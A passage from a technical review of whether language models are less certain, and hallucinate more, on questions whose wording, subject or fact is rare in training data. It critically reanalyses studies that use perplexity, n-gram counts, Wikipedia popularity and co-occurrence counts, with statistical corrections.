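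Researchers can still test the hypothesis when a model underestimates rare text, as long as the error grows steadily with rarity. The questions then stay in the same order, and a rank correlation depends only on the order. Overestimating garbled text is worse, because a badly typed question could score as high as a rare but well-formed one. Memorisation can also change the order. After about five passes through the training data, the underestimation had disappeared for the training sentences but not for new ones. A question that appeared word for word many times in training may therefore score higher than an equally natural question that didn't.

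These were small models of an artificial language, and LeBrun and colleagues warn that real language probably has more structure. *When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026) gives more recent evidence that the frequency order itself can be wrong, but in models that generate graphs, such as the structures of molecules. On one dataset, the models preserved the frequency order of common patterns well (rank correlation 0.91) but that of rare patterns poorly (0.42). If text behaves the same way, log-probability measures a question's commonness least accurately for rare questions, which matter most to the hypothesis.

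Direct evidence shows that log-probability follows training frequency to some extent. *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024) added an invented verb to the training text in varying amounts. Sentences with the verb became more probable as it appeared more often, and at about 1,000 occurrences they were as probable as the original sentences.

### Counting phrases in the training data

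Researchers can avoid the model's errors by counting text in the training data directly, if the developer has published it. Most developers haven't, so these studies use a few open models, such as RedPajama-INCITE from Together.ai and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI.

Reading through a trillion tokens for every query would take too long. A suffix array avoids this by listing every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. For "to be or not to be", the sorted list begins with the two positions where "be" starts and ends with the two where "to be" starts. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other, and a program can find the first and last by repeatedly halving the list. Finding each one takes about 41 halvings in a list of 1.3 trillion positions. The *Infini-gram* (2024) search engine applies this method to 5 trillion tokens, and its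 index takes 7 bytes per token.

Zhang and colleagues built a suffix array for RedPajama's 1.3 trillion tokens and looked up n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens. Their simplest measure is the average count over all the n-grams in a question:

$$S_{raw}(x) = \frac{1}{|G(x)|}\sum_{g \in G(x)} Count(g)$$

$G(x)$ is the set of n-grams in the question. A single frequent n-gram can dominate this average. One of the paper's examples is the question "Published on Feb 21, 1848, which two authors were responsible for the Communist ..." The paper lists counts for five of its 3-grams, ranging from about 4,600 for "21, 1848" to 1.6 million for "Manifesto", which accounts for 94% of the total. Taking logarithms of the counts before averaging would reduce the problem.

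Their other measure is an n-gram score, which estimates how predictable each token is from the few tokens before it:

$$S_{ng}(x) = \frac{1}{m-n+1}\sum_{t=1}^{m-n+1} \ln\frac{Count(g_t^{\,n}) + \epsilon}{Count(g_t^{\,n-1}) + \epsilon}$$

Here $g_t^{\,n}$ is the n-gram that starts at token $t$, and $g_t^{\,n-1}$ is the same n-gram without its last token. The constant $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ prevents division by zero. The measure is essentially a mean log-probability from a language model that consists only of counts.

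Many ordinary phrases never occur in the training data, which is a problem for both measures. Zhang and colleagues report the percentage of n-grams with a count of zero for three sets of questions: TriviaQA (trivia questions), NQ-Open (questions that people typed into Google), and CoQA (questions about a passage that the model can read).

| Questions | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams | 5-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
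| TriviaQA | 0.03% | 3.3% | 15.0% | 32.0% |
| NQ-Open | 0.06% | 4.8% | 21.1% | 44.4% |
| CoQA | 0.02% | 1.6% | 9.4% | 24.8% |

One of the missing phrases, "asked king to send him", is fairly ordinary. Whole questions will be missing far more often than five-token pieces, so researchers have to count short pieces instead. The frequency of a short piece may be a poor measure of how common the question is.

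The n-gram score handles missing phrases badly. If a 5-gram is missing but its first four tokens occur 1,000 times, the formula gives $\ln(10^{-11})$, or about −25 nats, which is low enough to dominate the average. If the first four tokens are missing too, the formula gives $\ln 1 = 0$, the same score as a perfectly predictable token. In NQ-Open, roughly 21% of 5-grams should score 0 for this reason, and another 23% should get the large penalty. Zhang and colleagues found that 5-grams predicted wrong answers less well than shorter n-grams and attributed this to missing data. The way the formula scores missing phrases probably widened the gap.

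Exact counts also miss paraphrases. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search engine that finds near matches in 1.4 trillion tokens, but its index is about twice the size of infini-gram's. Most of these counts depend on how the software splits words into tokens, so the single word "Manifesto" counts as a 3-gram. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) avoids this by indexing the raw characters.

### Estimating how well known the subject is

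If a common question means one about a common subject, the most direct measure is how often the subject's name occurs in the training data. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) searched Dolma, the 11-terabyte training set of the OLMo models, for every known name of each entity in a large database and added up the counts for each entity. About two-thirds of the entities with English names occurred fewer than 1,000 times, and only about 5% occurred more than 100,000 times.

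Names can be ambiguous. "US" is a name for the United States but also matches the word "us", so Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, used GPT-4.1 to remove aliases that could refer to something else. This reduces false matches but makes the count miss genuine mentions. The number of times a name has occurred also grows during training. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) therefore counts how often each name had occurred by the time each version of a model was saved, so researchers can compare a model with its own earlier versions.

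When the training data is secret, researchers use Wikipedia to estimate how common a subject is. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), for example, uses the average monthly views of the subject's page. Page views measure what people look up rather than what they write about, and a film release or a scandal can inflate them. Another estimate is the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on the subject. News affects this count less, but it is coarse because there are only a few hundred editions and many subjects appear in just one or two.

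Studies disagree about how well such estimates match real counts. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.81 between popularity and frequency in the Pile, an open training set, for 525 concepts. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports only 0.35 between page views and frequency in a sample of 200,000 Wikipedia articles. That sample has only about 100 million tokens, so its counts for rare subjects are probably very noisy.

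Mozafari and colleagues have the best data, with page views and counts in 7.4 trillion training tokens for 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products. The average rank correlation between page views and training counts was 0.76 overall, but only 0.41 among the most frequent subjects and 0.10 among the rarest, falling to 0.003 for the rarest people. Page views are therefore useful for distinguishing a famous person such as Einstein from a minor chemist, but nearly useless for ranking minor chemists by how often they appear in training data.

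Some benchmarks combine several statistics. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) estimates popularity from page views, site links, the length of the Wikipedia article and other figures, weighted by how well they predict the scores of 34 models. Its estimate of a question's difficulty, which includes this popularity measure, had a rank correlation of −0.40 with scores on held-out questions. Such a measure is useful for making a benchmark fair, but using it as evidence that popularity causes accuracy would be circular, because its weights were chosen to predict accuracy.

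### Estimating how often the data states the fact

Measuring how often a fact is stated requires counting its statements, which can be worded in many ways. The usual substitute is a co-occurrence count, the number of documents or passages that contain both the subject and the right answer. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, count cases where the two appear within 50 words of each other in the Pile and acknowledge that such counts are noisy.

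A co-occurrence count can overstate or understate how often the training data states a fact. If a chemist's name appears in 1,000 documents and "Paris" appears in 1% of all documents, we would expect about ten to contain both by chance, even if none of them gives her birthplace. The count can also miss a sentence such as "She was born there in 1951", which states the fact without naming the chemist or the city. *LMEnt* (2025) addresses this undercounting with a training set of 3.6 billion tokens in which software has linked mentions, including indirect ones such as pronouns, to the entities they refer to. That training set is very small by current standards, so the method has yet to cover the data behind a large model.

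The count is also the same in whichever direction the question is asked, although the model's knowledge may differ. OLMo 2 13B recognised that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego. He et al. found the same pattern for other facts that link a frequent name with a rare one. If models fall back on frequent answers, researchers would need a count for the most popular wrong answer as well as for the right one.

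| Measure | Version of the hypothesis it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Question log-probability | Wording and subject mixed together | Length, names, context and post-training all affect it |
| SLOR, or the difference between two wordings of a question | Common wording | Still relies on the model's own probabilities |
| N-gram counts | Mostly common wording | Many ordinary phrases have a count of zero |
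| Name counts | Common subject | Ambiguous names |
| Page views and language editions | Common subject | Poor at ranking rare subjects |
| Co-occurrence counts | Often-stated fact | Chance matches and missed paraphrases |

### Why a real correlation can look small

Random errors in either measure bring a correlation closer to zero. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects real differences and not noise. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, then on average:

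$$r_{observed} = r_{true} \times \sqrt{reliability_x \times reliability_y}$$

Suppose the true correlation between commonness and answer uncertainty is −0.5. If the measure of commonness has a reliability of 0.5 and the measure of uncertainty 0.6, the expected observed correlation is $-0.5 \times \sqrt{0.3}$, or about −0.27. A reliability of 0.5 is not especially pessimistic, because even if corpus counts were perfect, the overall correlation of 0.76 that Mozafari and colleagues found between page views and corpus counts would imply a reliability of only about 0.57 for page views. Semantic entropy also has measurement error, since it is usually estimated from about ten samples.

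Counting errors can also make a question's wording appear to affect uncertainty when only the frequency of the fact does. Suppose the commonness of the wording has no effect of its own, but correlates at 0.6 with how often the data states the fact, which in turn correlates at −0.5 with uncertainty. The commonness of the wording will then correlate with uncertainty at −0.3. If we control for a perfect count of how often the fact is stated, the partial correlation is zero. If the count has a reliability of 0.5, the partial correlation is about −0.18.

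With 200 questions and a true correlation of zero, chance alone would produce a correlation between about −0.14 and 0.14 in 95% of studies. A study of that size would usually detect a correlation of 0.27, but its 95% interval would run from about 0.14 to 0.40, which is too wide to tell whether the relationship is weak or moderate. Narrowing the range around zero to ±0.05 takes about 1,500 questions. The false partial correlation of −0.18 would also be statistically significant with 200 questions, and a larger sample would only strengthen the apparent evidence for it.

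Finally, a benchmark may contain too narrow a range of questions. If commonness varies only half as much in the benchmark as among questions in general, a true correlation of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.28, even with perfect measurement. Conversely, Mozafari and colleagues kept only the 200 rarest and 200 most frequent of the 5,000 subjects they sampled in each category, which probably made their overall figure of 0.76 higher than it would be for a random sample.

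The range of frequencies matters even more if uncertainty falls steeply over the first few mentions of a fact and then stays flat, as it does for an ideal learner. A trivia benchmark whose answers all appear hundreds of times in the training data would show almost no correlation between frequency and uncertainty, even if rarity has a large effect on questions outside the benchmark.

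## Studies of the question's wording

The most direct test of the hypothesis would be to compute the log-probability of each question under a model, measure the semantic entropy of the same model's answers, and correlate the two. A brief search found no study that does this, though one may exist. The gap is odd because the test takes little compute. A model answering 1,500 questions ten times each would generate only 15,000 short answers.

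The evidence that does exist is indirect. Several groups have checked whether models are more likely to get improbable questions wrong, which concerns error and not uncertainty. Most of them report perplexity, which is the mean log-probability in another form:

$$PPL(x) = e^{-MeanLP(x)}$$

Less probable questions have higher perplexity. A question with a mean log-probability of −3 nats per token has a perplexity of about 20, and one with a mean of −5 has a perplexity of about 148.

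### Improbable questions and wrong answers

Zhang and colleagues compared their phrase counts from RedPajama's training data with the answers of two RedPajama-INCITE models, which have 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They gave each model a few solved examples, then questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and CoQA. The researchers drew one answer at random per question and counted it as a hallucination if it didn't exactly match a reference answer. They also tried a looser rule that accepted partial overlap.

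In TriviaQA and NQ-Open, the frequency of a question's phrases distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.6. There was no measurable link in CoQA. Results were similar for both models and both rules for marking answers.

An AUROC of 0.6 is easier to judge as a correlation. The conversion takes two steps:

$$d = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(AUROC) \qquad\qquad r = \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2 + 4}}$$

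Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and $d$ is the gap between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations. For an AUROC of 0.6, $\Phi^{-1}(0.6)$ is 0.253, so $d$ is 0.36 and the correlation between commonness and being right is about 0.18. This assumes that scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, and that there are as many right answers as wrong ones. If only 20% of the answers were wrong, the same AUROC would give a correlation of 0.14.

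A correlation of 0.18 is weak. It accounts for about 3% of the variation in whether answers are right. If half the answers in a set were right, someone using it to sort them into right and wrong would succeed about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The figure seems to hold in newer models, though. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) used question perplexity as one of several baselines for predicting whether a model would answer correctly. They tested Phi-3-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on TriviaQA, SciQ (science questions) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). The models used greedy decoding, so their answers did not depend on random sampling.

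| Questions | Models | AUROC | Approximate correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA and NQ-Open | RedPajama-INCITE | about 0.6 | 0.18 |
| TriviaQA | Phi-3-mini, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 | 0.59 to 0.62 | 0.15 to 0.21 |
| SciQ | Phi-3-mini, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 | 0.58 to 0.60 | 0.14 to 0.18 |
| GSM8K | Phi-3-mini, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 | 0.53 to 0.54 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| CoQA | RedPajama-INCITE | no measurable link | about 0 |

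These results are unlikely to be due to chance, because TriviaQA and SciQ each supplied about 9,000 test questions. One flaw is that Chen and colleagues included the tokens of the surrounding prompt when they computed each question's perplexity. Those tokens are the same every time, but they make up a larger share of the average when the question is short, so the score partly reflects question length.

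The link is strongest where the model has to recall a fact. It is weaker in CoQA, where the model can read the answer in the passage, and in GSM8K, where it has to work the answer out. The missing-facts theory predicts roughly this pattern, since a gap in the training data matters only if the answer has to come from there. If unfamiliar wording generally interfered with a model's processing, we would expect it to cause errors in reading and arithmetic too.

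A second result from mathematics supports the same conclusion, though less strongly than it first appears to. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, over 64 attempts at each problem, with the entropy of the model's token predictions on the problem's text. Entropy is closely related to perplexity, but it measures how uncertain the model is about each next token, while perplexity measures how improbable the model rated the tokens that actually appeared. The average rank correlation over three sets of competition problems was 0.07, with slightly better accuracy on the higher-entropy problems. Two of the sets, from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations, have only 30 problems each. Chance alone could produce an average as far as 0.17 from zero, so a weak correlation in either direction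 remains possible.

### Wording or subject?

Even the weak relationship found for trivia questions may have little to do with wording. Zhang and colleagues counted every short run of tokens in each question and also had GPT-4o pick out the question's key phrases. For the question about who wrote the Communist Manifesto, these included "Communist Manifesto" and "authors of Communist Manifesto". Among the raw counts, the average frequency of these key phrases was often the most useful measure taken from the question. But a count of "Communist Manifesto" mostly measures how much text there is about the Manifesto, so this result bears mainly on the common-subject version of the hypothesis.

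Their filtering experiment gives a hint in the same direction. When they discarded phrases made up mostly of words such as "the" and "of", the predictions improved slightly, particularly for the shorter phrases. Those phrases carry a lot of information about a question's wording and almost none about its topic. The improvement was too small to be strong evidence by itself.

In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues compared the 3-gram scores of TriviaQA questions that the model got right with those of questions it got wrong, and found a difference in the expected direction ($t = -4.21$, $p = 0.000027$). They warn that a large sample makes even a tiny difference significant. If the two groups were the same size, a $t$ of that size could come from about 550 questions with an AUROC of 0.6, or from 5,000 questions with an AUROC of only 0.53 and a correlation of about 0.06. Chance alone is therefore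 an unlikely explanation for the difference, but the link between 3-gram score and correctness could be much weaker than the headline figure suggests.

Phrase counts are a noisy measure of how common a wording is, but noise from missing phrases is probably not hiding a strong relationship. Perplexity doesn't depend on exact matches in the training data, and it gave almost the same AUROC on TriviaQA.

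### The probability of the answer

Zhang and colleagues also measured the log-probability of each answer given its question. It predicted error better than any other single measure on all three benchmarks. In a balanced sample of TriviaQA answers, a single cutoff on this measure classified 76% correctly.

An answer isn't necessarily likely to be right just because it is common, since a rare name can have a high probability as the answer to a particular question. Zhang and colleagues counted how often answers appeared in the training data and found an S-shaped relationship between frequency and accuracy. Very frequent answers were often wrong, apparently because they were stock phrases. Below a certain frequency, where answers tended to be real names, more frequent answers were more often right.

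In CoQA, a high frequency of the answer in the training data was a strong sign that it was right, but the association was noticeably weaker under the looser marking rule. Short answers occur more often in any text and are also more likely to match a reference exactly, so answer length may explain some of the association.

Combining these measures produced the paper's largest result. Zhang and colleagues trained decision trees, which sort answers by a series of cutoffs, to tell right answers from wrong ones. They first used only the answer's log-probability, then added the question's log-probability and the best counts from the question and the answer. With three levels of cutoffs and raw counts, the trees' accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.1% on TriviaQA, from 71.2% to 72.8% on CoQA, and from 58.8% to 72.7% on NQ-Open.

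The NQ-Open jump looks like good evidence that training frequency matters, but there are several problems with it:

- The starting point was low. A single cutoff on the answer's log-probability reached 64.2%, so the more complicated tree was a poor baseline.
- The test sets seem to have been tiny. Almost all the average accuracies for NQ-Open under exact matching are multiples of 1/165, as they would be for five test sets of 33 questions each. The margin of error for one such set is about 17 percentage points.
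- The added measures include counts for the answer, so the gain can't be credited to the question.

The data also contain an artefact. The models were given solved examples in which each question began with "Q:", and they sometimes printed "Q:" instead of answering. This happened even with a question on a well-known subject, when the Tower of London was finished. All these outputs have the same frequency score, so a tree can isolate them with two cutoffs, and the tree that Zhang and colleagues display does this for a group of 57 wrong answers. This is useful for detecting a formatting failure, but it is unrelated to how rare the questions are.

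The artefact may not explain the whole jump. The displayed tree uses n-gram scores, and such trees averaged 55.2% on NQ-Open, worse than the baseline. The 72.7% came from trees that used raw counts, which could rely on the same artefact because every "Q:" also has the same raw count. Zhang and colleagues also checked stability by training 200 trees on resampled data. The share of test questions on which all 200 agreed rose from zero to 6%, which is two questions if the test set had 33. Under the looser marking rule, accuracy still rose from 50.1% to 61.0% with less variation between runs, so some of the gain is probably real.

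### Perplexity in R-Tuning

An older result looks much more favourable to the hypothesis, but it compares questions by whether the model answered them correctly, not by how uncertain it was. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one that counted phrases, tried to train models to admit when they were unsure. They had each model answer its training questions once, labelled the questions it got right "certain" and the others "uncertain", and compared the average perplexity of the two groups. A model could therefore be entirely confident about a question in the "uncertain" group.

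Each cell gives the average perplexity of the questions that the model answered correctly, then of those it answered wrongly:

| Questions | OpenLLaMA 3B | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (facts about named people and places) | 57.9 / 63.1 | 45.8 / 52.1 | 42.8 / 48.8 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 33.0 / 462.4 | 22.2 / 115.9 | 22.1 / 81.4 |
| WiCE (does the evidence support a claim?) | 61.3 / 203.4 | 20.9 / 19.4 | 17.7 / 19.6 |
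| HotpotQA (questions with documents) | 144.9 / 170.4 | 50.0 / 60.2 | 42.6 / 55.2 |
| FEVER (does the evidence support a claim?) | 88.4 / 72.1 | 38.5 / 43.7 | 39.0 / 44.1 |

The wrongly answered questions had higher perplexity in 13 of the 15 comparisons. *R-Tuning* interprets this as a sign that those questions were unfamiliar to the models and outside their knowledge.

The largest gap in the table, OpenLLaMA 3B's fourteenfold difference on MMLU, can't mean that, because the model answered only about 21% of similar MMLU questions correctly, and guessing among four options would give 25%. If a model is guessing, whether it gets a question right isn't evidence of what it knows. The gap more likely comes from a handful of extreme values, because an ordinary average of perplexities depends heavily on the largest ones. If 99 questions have a perplexity of 30 and one has a perplexity of 40,000,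 the average is about 430. Averaging the logarithms instead would have avoided this.

For WiCE, HotpotQA and FEVER, the perplexity covers both the question and the accompanying evidence or documents, which can be far longer than the question. The perplexities for these three datasets therefore mostly reflect that added text.

In the cleanest comparison, which uses ParaRel, wrongly answered questions had modestly higher perplexity (9% to 14%) than correctly answered ones. But ParaRel's questions, such as "Which country is Georgi Parvanov a citizen of?", are built from templates. Within one template only the name changes, so a difference in perplexity reflects how predictable the name is. Between templates, the kind of fact changes along with the wording, and some kinds are harder to know than others. The comparison is therefore mostly about subjects and facts, although it is usually presented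 as evidence about questions.

*R-Tuning* also comes closest to a direct test. The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo each question five times, with step-by-step reasoning, and computed the entropy of its answers. The average entropy was 0.48 for the ParaRel questions that LLaMA 7B had answered correctly and 0.69 for those it had answered incorrectly. In 13 of the 15 comparisons between correctly and incorrectly answered questions, the group with the higher perplexity also had the higher entropy. One of the 13 was OpenLLaMA 3B on FEVER, where the correctly answered questions had both the higher perplexity and the higher entropy.

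This fits the hypothesis, but it compares group averages from different models, with perplexities from the LLaMA models and answers from GPT-3.5-turbo. The 15 comparisons also reuse the same five sets of questions, so they are much weaker evidence than 15 independent results would be. The sizes of the gaps don't match either. The fourteenfold perplexity gap on MMLU goes with an entropy gap of only 0.04, while the 9% perplexity gap on ParaRel for the same model goes with an entropy gap of 0.28. The simplest explanation is that some questions are hard for every model, and that hard questions tend to contain unusual names.

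Model size raises another difficulty for the common-wording version. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023) reports that the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 2 had almost the same perplexity on the same prompts. Larger models have generally learned many more facts, so they should be certain about many questions that smaller ones are uncertain about. If both models assign a question the same probability, that probability can't explain the difference in certainty. Perplexity could still help to rank questions within one model, but it seems to depend more on a question's text than on what a particular model has learned.

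### Differences between tasks

Pooling many kinds of task in one study can make perplexity look like a much better predictor of hallucination than it is for individual questions. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, tested perplexity on 15 kinds of task with Llama 2 7B. They included it because of the common-wording idea. They reasoned that if a model had trained on every possible question together with a faithful answer, predicting hallucination would only require checking whether a question was in the training data, and they used perplexity as a substitute for that check.

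For each kind of task, the researchers chose the perplexity cutoff that best separated good from hallucinated responses in one set of examples, then applied it to another. The cutoff was right 50% of the time in translation and 92% of the time in data-to-text tasks, where the model turns structured records into sentences.

The second number is much too high to take as the effect of rare wording, because the trivia studies found only a weak relationship. The 15 kinds of task draw on more than 700 datasets, many with their own instructions and formats. If a model does badly on one dataset and that dataset's format has a high perplexity, a perplexity cutoff can separate it from the others without distinguishing common from rare questions within it. Ji and colleagues also assigned labels only where three automatic measures of quality agreed, which excludes borderline responses and makes every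 method look better. A fairer test would compare questions within a single dataset, as the trivia studies do.

### From error to uncertainty

All these correlations concern error, and how much they say about uncertainty depends on how closely the two go together. Sometimes they barely do. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applies semantic entropy to TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, with five sampled answers per question. Average entropy was 0.06 for correct answers and 0.12 for incorrect ones, and the AUROC was only 0.58. (The paper also gives the gap between the groups as 0.47 standard deviations. The conversion formula above would turn that into an AUROC of 0.63, so conversions of this kind are only rough.)

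If a study measures only errors, a misconception that the model repeats counts as evidence against the hypothesis that models are more certain about common questions. But a consistent answer to a common question fits that hypothesis, even when the answer is wrong. A benchmark with many such questions will therefore understate the link between how common a question is and how certain the model is.

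Errors are also a weak proxy for how much a model's answers vary in arithmetic. Chen and colleagues found that the semantic entropy of Qwen2.5 14B's answers to GSM8K problems predicted errors poorly, with an AUROC of 0.60, though better than the perplexity of the question, which had an AUROC of 0.54. The near-zero link between question perplexity and error in GSM8K therefore leaves open whether improbable problems make the model's answers vary more.

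Some arithmetic shows how little the error studies settle. Suppose that commonness has a correlation of −0.18 with error, as in the trivia studies. Suppose also that semantic entropy has a correlation of 0.50 with error, which is roughly what the average AUROC of 0.790 reported by Farquhar and colleagues implies. If $a$ and $b$ are these two correlations, the correlation between commonness and entropy must lie in the range

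$$ab \;\pm\; \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

which here runs from −0.94 to 0.76. If rare questions cause errors only by making the model uncertain, the correlation would be about −0.36, twice as strong as the link with error. If they cause only confident errors, it could be zero. The two inputs come from different models and questions, so −0.36 is an illustration and not an estimate.

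## Studies of how well known the subject and the fact are

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that language models answer a question correctly more often when more documents in their training data mention both its subject and its right answer. To count these documents, the researchers used software to identify which person, place or thing each mention referred to. The pattern appeared in several question sets and training sets and in models of up to 176 billion parameters, and a retraining experiment suggested that it is partly causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimates that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer questions about them competitively from memory. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues likewise found that models do better on questions about popular subjects.

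These results concern accuracy, which limits uncertainty in only one direction. Suppose a model's sampled answers are wrong a share $\varepsilon$ of the time, and each question has $K$ possible answers. A standard result called Fano's inequality then caps the average entropy of the answers:

$$H \;\le\; -\varepsilon \ln \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\ln(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \ln(K-1)$$

If models answer questions about common facts almost perfectly, they must also be fairly certain of their answers. With 1,000 possible answers and a 5% error rate, the average entropy can't exceed 0.54 nats. With an 80% error rate, the maximum rises to 6.0 nats, but the entropy could also be zero, because the model might always give the same answer to a given question, even when that answer is wrong. Poor accuracy on rare facts therefore doesn't show whether the answers vary, so researchers have to measure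 uncertainty or confidence directly.

### Confidence about films, songs and basketball players

In *How Knowledge Popularity Influences and Enhances LLM Knowledge Boundary Perception*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) measured models' confidence as well as their accuracy. They asked models who directed a film, who performed a song, and where a basketball player was born. Filtering left 8,184 questions about films, 852 about songs and 13,136 about players. They estimated how well known each subject was from the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it, and how frequent each fact was from the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the answer.

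The models used greedy decoding, so each question got one answer. Confidence was the average probability of that answer's tokens:

$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} p(g_i \mid g_{<i})$$

Here $g_1$ to $g_T$ are the tokens of the answer, and each token's probability is conditioned on the question and the earlier tokens. The average of these probabilities can be much higher than the probability of the whole answer. If a director's name has three tokens with probabilities 0.3, 0.99 and 0.99, the confidence is 0.76, but the model would produce that name only about 29% of the time when sampling. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the first token, because the rest of a familiar name is easy to predict from it.

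The table gives the results for the three models in the original study. The last three columns are rank correlations with confidence.

| Questions and model | Right answers | Mean confidence | Subject's popularity | Co-occurrence with the right answer | Co-occurrence with the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, Llama 3 8B | 73% | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Films, Qwen2 7B | 43% | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
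| Films, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95% | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Songs, Llama 3 8B | 39% | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Songs, Qwen2 7B | 26% | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Songs, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Basketball, Llama 3 8B | 13% | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Basketball, Qwen2 7B | 10% | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Basketball, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35% | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

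All nine correlations between the subject's popularity and the model's confidence are positive, with an average of 0.29. This is decent evidence for the common-subject version of the hypothesis. The subject's co-occurrence with the right answer is the closest measure here to how often the fact appears in the training data. For films and songs, it correlates more strongly with confidence than popularity does in every case.

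The last column needs more careful interpretation because co-occurrence with the model's answer depends on both the question and the answer, so it can't be computed until the model has replied. It also partly reflects the fact that confident answers are more often right, since right answers appear alongside the subject in Wikipedia more often than wrong ones do.

The basketball results don't fit well with the missing-facts theory, which predicts that frequency matters most for facts with few mentions. Most of these players are obscure, yet co-occurrence had almost no link with the confidence of Llama 3 or Qwen2. Co-occurrence may be a poor measure of how often the training data states a player's birthplace. An article that mentions a film and a director together probably does so because the director made the film, but an article on a player who spent ten years in Chicago will mention Chicago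 even if he was born elsewhere. Ni and colleagues suggest another reason, that the models often didn't know the player and named a well-known city instead.

Uncertainty may also depend on how a fact's count compares with the counts of competing facts, rather than on the raw count. The songs in the study co-occurred with their performers more often than the films did with their directors, but GPT-3.5 answered fewer of the song questions correctly. Ni and colleagues attribute this to the performers' many other associations. A singer's name appears with dozens of songs, so each pairing competes with many others. The result fits this explanation, but a comparison between whole question sets is weak evidence because films and songs differ in many other ways.

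Ni and colleagues also point out that the subject's popularity correlated more strongly with confidence than with accuracy in seven of the nine cases. They suggest that familiarity with a subject may make models confident even when they don't know the answer. But the two correlations aren't directly comparable, because each answer is either right or wrong, which limits how strongly accuracy can correlate with popularity. If a share $p$ of the answers are right, the highest possible rank correlation is about $\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$. For GPT-3.5 on films, where 95% of the answers were right, this maximum is only 0.39. If we divide each accuracy correlation by its own maximum, the confidence correlation is higher in only four cases, and one of those is nearly a tie. The suggestion could still be true, but these correlations are poor evidence for it.

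### Separating the subject from the fact

Famous subjects have more facts written about them, so the correlation between popularity and confidence could come entirely from how often the data states the fact. A revised version of the study adds three larger or newer Qwen2.5 models and reports partial correlations. With co-occurrence held constant, the subject's popularity had a partial correlation with confidence of about 0.04 to 0.26. The partial correlations for co-occurrence with the model's answer were 0.17 to 0.61 for films and songs, but near zero for basketball in most models.

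It would be a mistake to conclude from these figures that the subject's popularity hardly matters. The partial correlation between $x$ and $y$, with $z$ held constant, is

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

For Llama 3's answers about films, confidence has a correlation of 0.40 with the film's popularity and 0.65 with how often the film co-occurs with the model's answer. If popularity and co-occurrence correlate at 0.5 (an assumed figure), the partial correlation between popularity and confidence, controlling for co-occurrence, is only 0.12. If they correlate at 0.62, it is zero. But popularity may well affect confidence through co-occurrence, because a famous film gets more articles and those articles name its director. In that case, popularity's total effect on confidence is the full 0.40, and the partial correlation removes the part that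 acts through co-occurrence. The raw correlation is therefore the better figure for predicting a model's confidence from a film's popularity.

The missing-facts theory predicts that popularity has no effect once we control for how often the training data states the fact, but the partial correlations are small and positive. A familiar name might raise confidence by itself, or an imperfect count might have produced a false effect. Ni and colleagues counted articles in Wikipedia, not in the models' training data, and their count has gaps. For example, Llama 3 correctly named Rob Epstein as a director of *The Celluloid Closet* with a confidence of 0.99, yet they found no article that mentions both. So we can't tell from the partial correlations whether subject popularity has any direct effect.

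The measure of confidence also limits what the results show about uncertainty. Greedy decoding doesn't show what else a model might have said, so a confidence of 0.76 could belong to an answer the model nearly always gives or, as in the example of the three tokens, to one it gives less than a third of the time. Averaging over tokens may also create some of the correlation, because once a model has begun a famous director's name, the remaining tokens are easier to predict than those of an obscure one. Semantic entropy would avoid both problems. The filtering is another limitation, because it removed any question for which some model's answer was blank or matched no entity in Wikidata, the database behind the questions. That probably removed most refusals, so the results describe only cases where every model gave an answer.

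### Confident answers about obscure subjects

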